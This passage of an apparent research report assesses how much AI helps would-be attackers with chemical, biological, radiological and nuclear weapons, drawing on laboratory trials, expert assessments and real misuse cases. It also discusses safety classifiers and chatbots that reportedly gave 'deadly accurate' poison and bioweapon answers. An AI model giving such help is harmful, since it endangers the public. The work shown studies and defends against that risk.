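Graders also judge only what is on the page. Anthropic warned in November 2025 that written protocols might be a poor guide to what happens when someone carries them out. It added in 2026 that even a perfect protocol for this virus would leave a significant gap between the written steps and carrying them out, because the work is hard even for experts. AI may also make answers look better than they are. In the study of 57 novices, answers written with AI were longer and more often set out as numbered steps, but slightly less clear. Graders may find it harder to ignore style when judging an open-ended plan than when using an answer key.

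Nobody has checked whether these marks predict which weapons plans would work, because that would mean carrying out the plans. Researchers could test similar marks on harmless procedures by having people write a protocol and then follow it. If high-scoring protocols worked much more often than low-scoring ones, paper trials would deserve more weight.

Low scores can also be misleading, because the trials usually end when a participant hands in a plan. A real group could retry a failed step, so some errors that graders count as fatal would only delay it and use up materials.

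## Trials of AI help in the laboratory

A few researchers have put people at a laboratory bench and checked what they produced, because written plans don't show whether people can carry them out. Such trials are rare because they need equipment, safety staff and months of participants' time. The largest public one cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and employs one of the trial's researchers.

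### Eight weeks in a shared laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial tested whether AI helps beginners with the kinds of laboratory work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and half studied biology or a related science. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone for up to 39 sessions of four hours each.

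Participants were given five tasks, all using harmless stand-ins: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus that does not cause disease, and measuring an amount of RNA. The main measure of success was completing the second, third and fourth tasks, which formed the core sequence. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

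The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus AI. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so refusals are unlikely to explain the results. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, though four of its members later admitted to using them occasionally. Excluding those four did not change any of the conclusions.

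The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. They lowered the pass mark for virus production after the study ended, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, partly funded the study. The researchers consulted funders on the design but gave them no authority over it. They also registered their main measure in advance, which left little room to choose a convenient one later.

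### Success and failure by task

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring out liquids | 78% | 82% | 0.329 |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.752 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 0.290 |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.759** |

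The P value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its P value is below 0.05, and none of these results meets that threshold. Five people completed the core sequence with the internet alone, and four with AI.

Cell culture, which means keeping cells alive, came closest to a significant difference. The trial used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit. A two-sided test, which also checks whether AI made results worse, would give a P value of about 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7 percent with AI and 62.5 percent without (P = 0.025). That comparison is weaker evidence because leaving out people who quit can upset the balance that random assignment created. The researchers also did not correct for testing several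 tasks, which raises the chance that one looks significant by luck.

Differences in novices' reasoning ability mattered about as much as access to AI for success at cell culture. Access to AI multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a reasoning test, roughly the gap between an average person and someone who outscores five in six people, had about 1.9 times the odds.

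Assembling DNA was the AI group's weak point. Fourteen people in that group produced the harmless virus, compared with nine in the internet group, but only four of the fourteen completed the whole core sequence, compared with five of the nine. The DNA task required the models to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials, and they often got both wrong. AI users requested their first materials sooner than the internet group but were no better at requesting the right ones.

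### Faster progress, but few more finishers

The researchers also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. For 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group got that far. The steps are far from independent, because someone who is ahead at the second step tends to be ahead at the third. If they were independent, a result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. The researchers drew a more modest conclusion, estimating for each task a probability of between 81 and 96 percent that AI helped people get further.

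AI users also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and the typical successful participant needed three attempts instead of four.

Because so few people finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95 percent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74, a reduction of about a quarter, and 2.62 (the 95 percent credible interval). This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but the researchers chose the analysis after the trial had ended, and it applies to single tasks, which are easier than completing three.

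Over the eight weeks, AI users grew less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the AI users were probably disappointed with the models rather than the work. The AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day but also spent a lot of time watching videos. Both groups preferred YouTube to any single model, though this may be because votes for AI were split among several models. The internet group also had YouTube, so the trial measured only what AI adds for someone who can already watch a demonstration.

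### What the null result can rule out

Researchers often aim for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect they are looking for. The smallest difference that a trial of this kind can detect with that probability is approximately

*d* = (1.645 + 0.842) × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]

where *p*₁ is the success rate without AI, *p*₂ the rate with it, *n* the number of people in each group, and *d* the difference *p*₂ − *p*₁. The figure 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, and 0.842 to the 80 percent chance of detection. With 76 people per group, a baseline of 6.6 percent and a trial value of 20 percent for *p*₂, the formula gives

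*d* = 2.487 × √[(0.0616 + 0.16) / 76] ≈ 0.134

Adding 13.4 percentage points to the 6.6 percent baseline gives 20 percent, which matches the trial value. The AI group would therefore have needed a true success rate of roughly 20 percent, three times the baseline, for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. This calculation is approximate because the formula is less accurate when successes are this rare. The researchers calculated a similar 73 percent chance of detection if AI tripled the odds of success, and a 36 percent chance if it doubled them.

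The trial had little statistical power because the work was harder than expected. The researchers had assumed that 18.8 percent of participants would complete the core sequence without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Outside forecasters also overestimated the number of successes.

However, a trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, calculated before the results are known. Once they are known, the number of successes is more informative, as the following approximate figures show.

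| True success rate with AI | Chance that the trial would detect a benefit | Chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% (no effect) | 5% | 42% |
| 10% | 19% | 11% |
| 13% (about double) | 38% | 2% |
| 20% (about triple) | 80% | 0.02% |

If AI had raised the true success rate to 20 percent, a result this poor would occur in only about one in 4,000 trials. The result is therefore strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn a large share of novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. It is weaker evidence about the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's, because the internet group's true rate is also uncertain. Five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 14 percent. If the true rate was 3 percent, AI could have doubled it to 6 percent and the trial could still have had these results.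 The trial's confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

An increase from 3 to 6 percent would hardly change any one beginner's chance of success, but 30 more in every thousand beginners could do the work.

### The Los Alamos pilot

In December 2025 four scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, published a much smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten of the laboratory's employees with no experience of this kind of work tried to make a common laboratory bacterium produce a precursor of insulin. The task was harmless and took three days. Five people had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, five had only the internet, and everyone could try twice.

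| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Finished, and a test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

These differences are weak evidence that AI helped. If AI had no effect, chance alone would give the AI group at least as big a lead on the first attempt about one time in four. Experts also advised participants who got stuck, so the results after two attempts partly reflect the experts' help.

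The task was also too easy to show much uplift, because AI can't raise the success rate much if most people can finish without it. Active Site's tasks, by contrast, were so hard that almost nobody in either group completed the core sequence. A better task would fall in between, but the Los Alamos team expects finding one to take many rounds of testing with volunteers.

The pilot was more useful for its observations of how people worked. Volunteers first used a version of ChatGPT that could watch them through a camera and talk to them, but they found it distracting and mostly went back to reading text. It also repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve that problem, but its long answers slowed people down. This is weak evidence that live video advice cannot yet replace a mentor, although the products have changed since.

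The Los Alamos team concludes that studies like this should aim for detailed description instead of statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. Close observation can reveal why people fail, but companies and governments deciding on safeguards need to know how much AI changes the rate of failure. Measuring that change requires comparing large groups.

### Easier or harder than the real thing

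The Active Site trial surprised many experts, and METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat. METR also says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect of AI outside them, and there are reasons to suspect either.

Participants had several advantages that a clandestine group would lack. They worked in a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, with safety staff watching over them. The researchers simplified some of the work, especially the DNA task, and supplied what each task needed, so participants never had to use what they had made in an earlier stage. Completing the core sequence therefore meant passing three separate exercises, which is easier than completing one continuous project. Even so, about 94 percent of participants failed to complete the sequence.

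However, these advantages helped both groups, so it is clearer that they raised the success rates than that they changed the difference between them. It is not known how much AI would help with the parts of a project that the trial left out. It might help with planning and organising the work, in which case the trial misses some of its benefit. Or those parts might depend on money, premises and secrecy, where advice helps less.

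Inexperience with AI, by contrast, held back only the AI group. Its members had just four hours of training, and 40 percent never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, although that is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. People who use AI every day might have got more help from the same models. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, which is some evidence against this explanation. But heavy use may also be a sign of trouble, because people who are stuck ask more questions.

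The time limit may also have affected the results. The AI group was further along at almost every recorded step when the laboratory closed, so a few more weeks might have let more of its members finish. Participants could not study between sessions or ask other people for help, and they worked for an hourly wage and a bonus. Someone with a year to work and a strong motive would face different limits. But more time would also help people without AI, and it would do little for a user whose model keeps recommending the wrong materials.

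The trial supplied participants with a laboratory, so its 5 to 7 percent success rate is a poor guide to what a secret project could achieve. Participants also had limited practice with AI, which makes the estimated 1.4-fold gain a poor measure of how much a model could help someone skilled at using it.

### Newer models

According to METR, companies released four new frontier models during the trial. The AI group had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the study. METR proposes a new trial every six months, with quicker tests in between, and says that adding another model costs little once a team has recruited its participants.

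Most of the evidence about newer models comes from tests without a human novice. Turner describes one exploratory test, reported in OpenAI's system card, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to run a simulated laboratory. The company Sequitur Research asked the model to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and then design checks on its own results, which would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to plan the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, and nobody guided it once a run had started.

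A test like this is relevant to automated laboratories, where the finding that novices struggle with hands-on work would matter less. But the simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which hardly any terrorist group has. Mistakes in the simulation also have only the consequences that its designers programmed. The test has no threshold for concern, so its results cannot yet trigger a decision about safeguards.

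Some newer tests use records of real experiments. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 projects in drug discovery and genomics, up to a point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The agents had to commit to a next step, and graders marked their answers against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 percent of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 percent, while three other models scored between 18 and 30 percent. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

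These scores may be somewhat too harsh, because a laboratory's actual decision is not always the only good one. Still, a beginner with a failed experiment most needs help choosing what to try next. Reilly and colleagues also found that one-sentence hints were enough to show that the agents had the relevant knowledge. An experienced scientist could often supply such a hint, but a novice usually could not.

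Laboratory workers also need to interpret messy results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a set of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. Earlier tests used charts and images chosen for scientific papers, which tend to be cleaner than what people see at the bench. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models are not yet reliable laboratory assistants. Better interpretation would help with the kind of troubleshooting that many of Active Site's participants failed at, but only if users gave the model the right data and acted correctly on its answer.

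AI also contributed to real experiments in December 2025, when OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity startup, tested GPT-5 on laboratory work. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) described the result as opening a path to a bigger role for AI in science. Because a specialist company took part, the result is better evidence of what AI can do for professionals than of what it can do for beginners.

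### Experienced people at the bench

The Active Site trial and the Los Alamos pilot recruited only novices, so they cannot show how AI affects the work of a laboratory technician, a graduate student or a team of specialists. The paper trials and the hints in LabBench suggest that such people may benefit more from a model than novices do. The Active Site researchers offer this possible difference as one reason their results look less impressive than reports of AI speeding up the work of trained scientists.

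Trials of experienced people are harder to run. METR wrote in February 2026 that researchers should start piloting them immediately, but noted that expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the task is new research, and work that could have harmful uses needs closer oversight. Experts also differ from one another far more than beginners do. Someone with three years of practice and someone with twenty both count as experts, so two small groups could be unequal before the trial starts.

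Researchers could reduce that problem by having each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. Many experts would complete a routine task either way, so the study would also need a measure other than success or failure, such as how long the task took, how many attempts failed, or whether a specialist in one field could do work from another field.

The results would be directly relevant to AI companies' thresholds. Most of Active Site's participants were students who had not yet finished a degree, so the trial tested people with slightly less training than Anthropic's known-weapon threshold specifies. A trial of novices cannot show whether a model has reached the novel-weapon threshold.

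## AI and chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Nearly all the public evidence on AI uplift comes from biology. Chemicals account for more than four-fifths of the CBRN attacks and attempts in the Maryland database, but the largest published comparison in chemistry appears to be Anthropic's exercise with ten chemists, while Active Site's laboratory trial in biology had 153 participants.

### Why testing concentrates on biology

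Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 *System card* for Claude Opus 4.6 that it focuses mainly on the biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics. It ran no chemical tests of its own on that model, relying on monitoring instead, and left nuclear and radiological testing to the US government. The safety policy it adopted the same month also narrowed its thresholds from all four kinds of weapon to chemical and biological ones.

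A comparison of expected deaths supports putting biology first. A pandemic that killed a million people would kill as many as 50,000 chemical attacks that killed 20 people each. In the Maryland database, chemical attacks and attempts are only about eight or nine times as common as biological ones. At those death tolls, biology would account for more deaths if just one biological attempt in 5,000 caused such a pandemic. Nobody knows whether the chance is that high, and the comparison doesn't establish how much testing chemistry deserves.

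Anthropic's legal compliance rules also apply to incidents far smaller than a pandemic. They define a single incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Tokyo subway attack killed too few people to meet the death threshold, but a somewhat deadlier chemical attack would qualify, and so might a dirty bomb that closed a business district for months.

In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) criticise AI safety testing for focusing on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglecting states, terrorist groups and other weapons. They argue that virology results don't apply to other weapons, because making a chemical weapon or an improvised explosive involves entirely different technical steps. They also think that someone who asks an AI model about chemicals may be practising for a later biological attack, so a company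 that watches only for pandemics could miss an early warning. They give no example of this happening.

Anthropic has since done more on chemistry. In April 2026 two specialists in defence against chemical weapons tested Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic reports that their findings resembled those of its biology testers. Three chemists rated Mythos 5.1 in September and disagreed sharply about how much it helped. But all five automated tests Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.1 for this purpose were biological. According to the outside reviewers' *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the newest automated test for novel weapons they knew of was introduced in May and involved designing RNA.

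The complaint about organised groups is only partly fair, since Anthropic's novel-weapon threshold concerns well-resourced teams. However, the published exercises used individuals or teams of two or three people, often for about 16 hours. Such tests cannot show what AI would add to an organisation that can divide the work among dozens of people and keep going after a failure. Islamic State, for example, had factories, a university campus and years to use them.

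Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, also think biology gets too much attention, but for a different reason. They say that writers on AI and biology consider what attackers could do but ignore what they want to do, which exaggerates the biological danger and draws resources away from countering other weapons. Their main nuclear worry is that governments are putting AI into early warning and targeting systems. That is a serious risk, but it has little to do with terrorism.

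### Chemical weapons

AI could help most with the parts of a chemical weapons project that consist of finding and combining information. Bajema and Zarka surveyed specialists, of whom 17 to 34 answered each question on chemical weapons. The respondents strongly agreed that AI can help predict toxicity and screen possible compounds, given enough data. Bajema and Zarka expect people who already know some chemistry to gain the most, mainly in planning and procurement, and much less in turning a chemical into a weapon.

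AI advice does not supply the chemicals, and licensing rules and suspicious sellers are most likely to catch the large purchases needed to harm a crowd. Production also gets harder at larger scales because heat and fumes are harder to control, so a process that works in a small flask may fail or injure someone in a large vessel. A beginner may also act on a figure that the model made up. In chemistry, this mistake can poison the person doing the work, whereas in biology it usually means that nothing grows.

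Laboratory robots could take over some of this work, but Bajema and Zarka report that automation in chemistry lags behind automation in biology, because reaction conditions are complex and safety rules keep people involved. Several of their specialists thought the claim that AI and robots could automate most stages of production was overstated. Delivery would still depend on hands-on skill, experimentation and the weather.

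How much information a group lacks depends on what it is trying to do. The Maryland researchers' criminal file suggests that small-scale killing with these agents does not require an expert adviser, and the Iraqi bombers who used chlorine did not lack information either. Expertise matters more for military agents. Aum Shinrikyo was able to make sarin because it had trained chemists, while Islamic State, which had more money and space, is not known to have made any nerve agent. AI is therefore most likely to matter to groups that have some training, premises and supplies but no specialist. Few terrorist groups fit that description, but those that do are among the most dangerous.

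Bajema and Zarka expect chemical attackers to shift from large-scale use towards sabotage and targeted killing. If they are right, AI might lead to more small attacks without making a mass-casualty attack much more likely. Tests that measure only the risk of mass-casualty attacks would miss that increase.

In 2022 Urbina and colleagues reported that an AI system built for drug discovery could propose thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. The Future of Life Institute's *Chemical Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* warns that attackers might seek such new toxins because doctors would have no established treatment for them.

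Turning a proposed molecule into a weapon would still be difficult, however. The prediction may be wrong, and the attacker cannot easily find out without making and testing the substance. There may be no known way to make it, or it may break down within hours. The attacker would also have to produce enough of it, handle it safely and deliver it, as with a known agent, but without the decades of government research that made known agents usable. Bajema and Zarka point out that existing agents already work, so most attackers have little reason to invent new ones. A state that wants to escape detection or blame has more reason to do so, and it has the laboratories to investigate candidate molecules.

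### Nuclear weapons

No AI model can produce the enriched uranium or plutonium that a nuclear weapon needs. If a group had a one in 10,000 chance of obtaining enough material, its overall chance of success could be no higher, even if AI made every other step certain to succeed. AI could raise that limit only by helping the group obtain the material.

AI might help non-state actors a little. Bajema and Zarka mention better reconnaissance of staff, supply chains and weak points in physical security. The best defence is still strict guarding and accounting at the few places that hold nuclear material. States new to nuclear weapons could gain more, because they can produce their own material and could use AI to improve manufacturing or sort through technical data. The basic science has been public for decades, but the details of weapon design remain secret and are therefore mostly missing from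 AI models' training data.

The secrecy around nuclear weapons also makes it hard for a private company to evaluate the risks alone, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). Since February 2024, Anthropic has had a formal partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the nuclear stockpile. NNSA tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks and gives the company only general scores and guidance. Anthropic does not publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether newer models do better or worse.

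One public product of the partnership is a classifier, a program that sorts nuclear conversations into harmless and worrying ones. Anthropic built it using a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, which NNSA drew up after a year of testing. The developers checked the classifier with more than 300 prompts they had generated themselves rather than taken from users, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that it caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* gives its overall accuracy as 96 percent.

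These figures are encouraging but leave the rate of false alarms uncertain. If they all come from one test of about 300 prompts, only about 70 of those prompts were harmless. By the rule of three, finding no false alarms in 70 harmless prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4 percent. Real users are overwhelmingly students, engineers and people who follow the news. Even a 1 percent rate would produce 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations, which could make the few genuine alarms hard to find.

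Anthropic says the classifier worked well on real conversations in its early use, and that it would share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. Such a classifier protects only services that a company runs, so it does not prevent misuse of models that people can download and run themselves.

Some of the US government's closest cooperation with an AI developer has thus focused on the weapon that terrorists are least likely to build. This is still reasonable, because only the government has the secrets needed to judge a model's answers about that weapon, and because a hostile state might benefit from those answers even if a terrorist group could not.

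### Radiological weapons

For a dirty bomb, the material is much easier to find and the expertise matters less. The Goiânia accident is the clearest evidence, because the scavengers who opened the radiotherapy machine did not know what was inside it. To cause disruption, an attacker needs a dangerous source but does not need to understand it. Hospitals and companies that lock up, track and replace their sources therefore reduce the risk more than any filter on a chatbot's answers could.

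An AI adviser could also do little to raise the death toll, which depends mainly on how much radioactive material the attacker has and how long people stay near it. But AI might worsen fear and disruption, which are the more likely harms. Bajema and Zarka's specialists overwhelmingly agreed that AI-generated disinformation could complicate the response to a biological attack, and they held a similar view about chemical attacks. Bajema and Zarka did not assess radiological weapons separately, but the point should apply at least as strongly to a weapon that does harm mostly by causing alarm. False reports of radiation could cause some of the same disruption even without radioactive material.

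Radiological weapons are probably the least studied of the four CBRN weapon types in public work on AI. This gap matters less than the one in chemistry because a model can add less.

### Three official and expert assessments

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished a report on AI and CBRN threats in April 2024 and published it that June. The report concentrated on chemical and biological threats, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. DHS warned of attackers' "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office responsible, told GZERO Media that AI would lower barriers "for all actors" (*How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office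 sees the AI threat*). But DHS also accepted that access to a laboratory was still an obstacle, and it expected AI to help defenders too, according to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). DHS was warning about where the technology was heading, at a time when GPT-4 was among the strongest models.

The Vienna study is more sceptical. It concludes that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it speeds up people who already have skills and resources but does not bring novices up to their level. AI can lower barriers for everyone and still help experts most, so the two positions overlap. They differ over whether AI helps novices enough to matter. Later trials give the Vienna view some support for laboratory work but much less for computer-based problems, where novices with AI often outscored experts.

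Bajema and Zarka's paper came out in January 2026 but is dated September 2025, so its survey does not reflect models released this year. Most of the specialists surveyed came from the United States and allied countries, and they gave opinions without testing any model. A Pentagon agency that counters these weapons paid for the research.

Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) used five workshops with experts to identify priority research questions on risk assessment, crisis management and deterrence for *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, published by RAND in April 2026. They think AI could improve detection and response but could also give states and non-state actors more sophisticated weapons, and they do not say which effect will be larger. They focus largely on competition between the United States and China, so their research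 agenda is a poor guide to what a small terrorist group could do.

According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by October 2026 developers and government AI institutes had come to treat a major AI-enabled chemical attack as a credible concern, as well as cyber and biological attacks. The paper does not list radiological or nuclear attacks among these concerns.

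### Where information limits attackers most

The ranking below orders the four weapons by how much a non-state group's chance of causing the harm typical of each weapon would rise if the group gained only better information. The ranking is a judgment based on the history, the trials and the three assessments, and no single study supports all of it.

| Rank | Weapon | Main obstacles | How firm the ranking is |
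|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biological | Skill in growing, stabilising and spreading an organism | Fairly firm on first place, weak on the size of the effect |
| 2 | Chemical | Quantity, safe production and delivery, plus skill for military agents | Moderate, because few tests exist and the answer varies with the scale of attack |
| 3 | Radiological | Access to a strong source, and lack of interest | Firm that information matters little, weak on third place |
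| 4 | Nuclear | Fissile material | Very firm for groups that have none |

Biological weapons are the first concern with AI because their materials are the hardest to control and because Aum's biologists failed because they lacked the right knowledge. But if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that the missing skill cannot be put into words, better information will help less, even with biological weapons. Active Site's result fits her view, at least for mid-2025 models.

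Chemical weapons could rank higher as a risk if AI proved much better at guiding production than the few published ratings suggest. A trial with harmless chemicals, designed like Active Site's, would provide stronger evidence than more expert opinion.

The order of the last two, radiological and nuclear weapons, depends on what the ranking measures. A typical terrorist group has much more to learn about building a nuclear weapon than about scattering radioactive material, but learning it would change almost nothing because the group would still have no uranium or plutonium.

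## How attackers have used AI so far

Police files, interviews with former fighters and AI companies' records give some idea of what violent people have asked AI for. Most of the known cases involve conventional weapons, and none of the cases described below produced a working CBRN weapon.

| Case | Weapon | Reported use of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Vehicle bomb | Questions about explosives and ammunition | Bomber dead, seven people slightly hurt |
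| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Car bomb | Questions about explosives | Bomber dead, four people hurt |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Knife | Help with a manifesto | Classmates stabbed |
| Boko Haram, about 2023 to 2025 | Bombs and guns | Weapons advice, tactics, reviews of past attacks | Gains that former members described but nobody measured |
| Northern Yemen, reported in 2026 | Guided rocket and missiles | Guidance software | One field test, which apparently failed |
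| Gujarat, India, 2025 | Ricin | Advice on preparations | Arrest before any attack |

### Lone attackers

On 1 January 2025 a US Army special forces soldier blew up a rented vehicle outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, moments after shooting himself. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. The sheriff called it the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. OpenAI said the answers contained only public information and came with warnings. He could probably have found the same information with a search engine. He also had years of military training, but a federal explosives official said the bomb was cruder than that training would suggest.

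Four months later a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself. According to a federal complaint against another man, records from an AI chat app showed that the bomber had researched explosives. Prosecutors accused the other man of shipping him a key ingredient, but the accused died in custody before any trial. Instructions for such bombs existed decades before chatbots. AI may have saved the bomber some time, but if prosecutors were right, he still needed someone else to supply the material.

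In other cases AI contributed even less to the weapon. The 16-year-old who stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala wrote his manifesto with ChatGPT's help, according to the German broadcaster DW. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) describes most of the sinister help that chatbots have allegedly given as general advice and encouragement. Encouragement may lead someone to attempt an attack they had only fantasized about, but it doesn't make a weapon easier to build.

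Chatbots might help a bomber more with secrecy than with explosives. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, points out that police foil a large share of bomb plots, and that AI could reduce plotters' need to contact other people.

However, investigators recovered chatbot records in both American bombings, and a company could in principle notice a plot before the attack, though it would then have to alert someone. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* reports that before one shooting, the attacker allegedly planned with ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not contact local police even though its safety team had recommended it.

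### Boko Haram and the Yemeni rocket

The most detailed account of a terrorist organisation using AI comes from north-east Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two rival factions. They described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to identify captured equipment, repair weapons, improve bombs and review attacks afterwards. Jihadists from abroad trained selected commanders, with 30 to 50 people at one session. Both factions set up specialist AI units, which put commanders' questions to the models and passed the answers back. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the use continued until at least mid-2025.

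One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that 20 men were sometimes enough. Others credited AI with more powerful bombs. These accounts are recollections, and a group that has fought for years improves with practice anyway. Juelich did not measure how much AI helped or claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

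Attackers could have found some of this information with a search engine or in a library. Boko Haram members reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, and Pearl writes that a reputable book on the subject would probably have helped too. But the factions paid for subscriptions, assigned people to the work and brought in trainers, which suggests their commanders found AI more useful than the sources they already had.

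The Yemeni case is stronger evidence that AI can give help no search engine could. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of human software engineers. The cell was working on a guided rocket and two missile projects, one with a stated range goal above 2,000 kilometres. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, using one to write code, another to do research and a third to check the code. Within hours of test-firing a rocket, they asked Claude why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon.

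Anthropic did not identify the cell, but the context points to the Houthi movement, which controls much of northern Yemen, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. If so, the engineers had territory, hardware and a supply of rockets, so their case is a poor guide to what a small terrorist cell could do. Anthropic's other weapons-development cases, in Russia and China, also involved people who already had expertise and access to hardware, including a Russian team building software for a swarm of attack drones.

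Boko Haram and the Yemeni engineers already had weapons, materials and people before they used AI, so advice was one of the few things they lacked. Both could also try an idea, see what happened and ask the AI again, which is rarely safe with a toxic or infectious agent.

### Requests, attempts and weapons

Someone who asks a chatbot how to make a poison may be a novelist, a worried parent or a murderer, but reports about AI and CBRN weapons often treat such a question as a plot. A capable attempt requires intent, relevant skill and access to materials, and the weapon itself needs a working agent and a way to deliver it.

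The largest public body of evidence on requests to chatbots for help making weapons comes from the Wall Street Journal. It reported in July 2026 that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, beginning in summer 2025. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate" (the Journal's report, quoted by Pearl). Employees said even high school biology students could have followed some of the step-by-step guides, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report them to the authorities, and the law did not require it to. It says it refers cases to police when it judges the danger real and credible.

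ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 800 such people would be one in a million. OpenAI will have missed some dangerous users, and many of the people it did detect were probably curious or testing the system. The Journal's findings strongly suggest that ChatGPT did not reliably refuse such requests in 2025, but they provide little evidence of how many of the people asking had a laboratory, materials or any plan to hurt someone.

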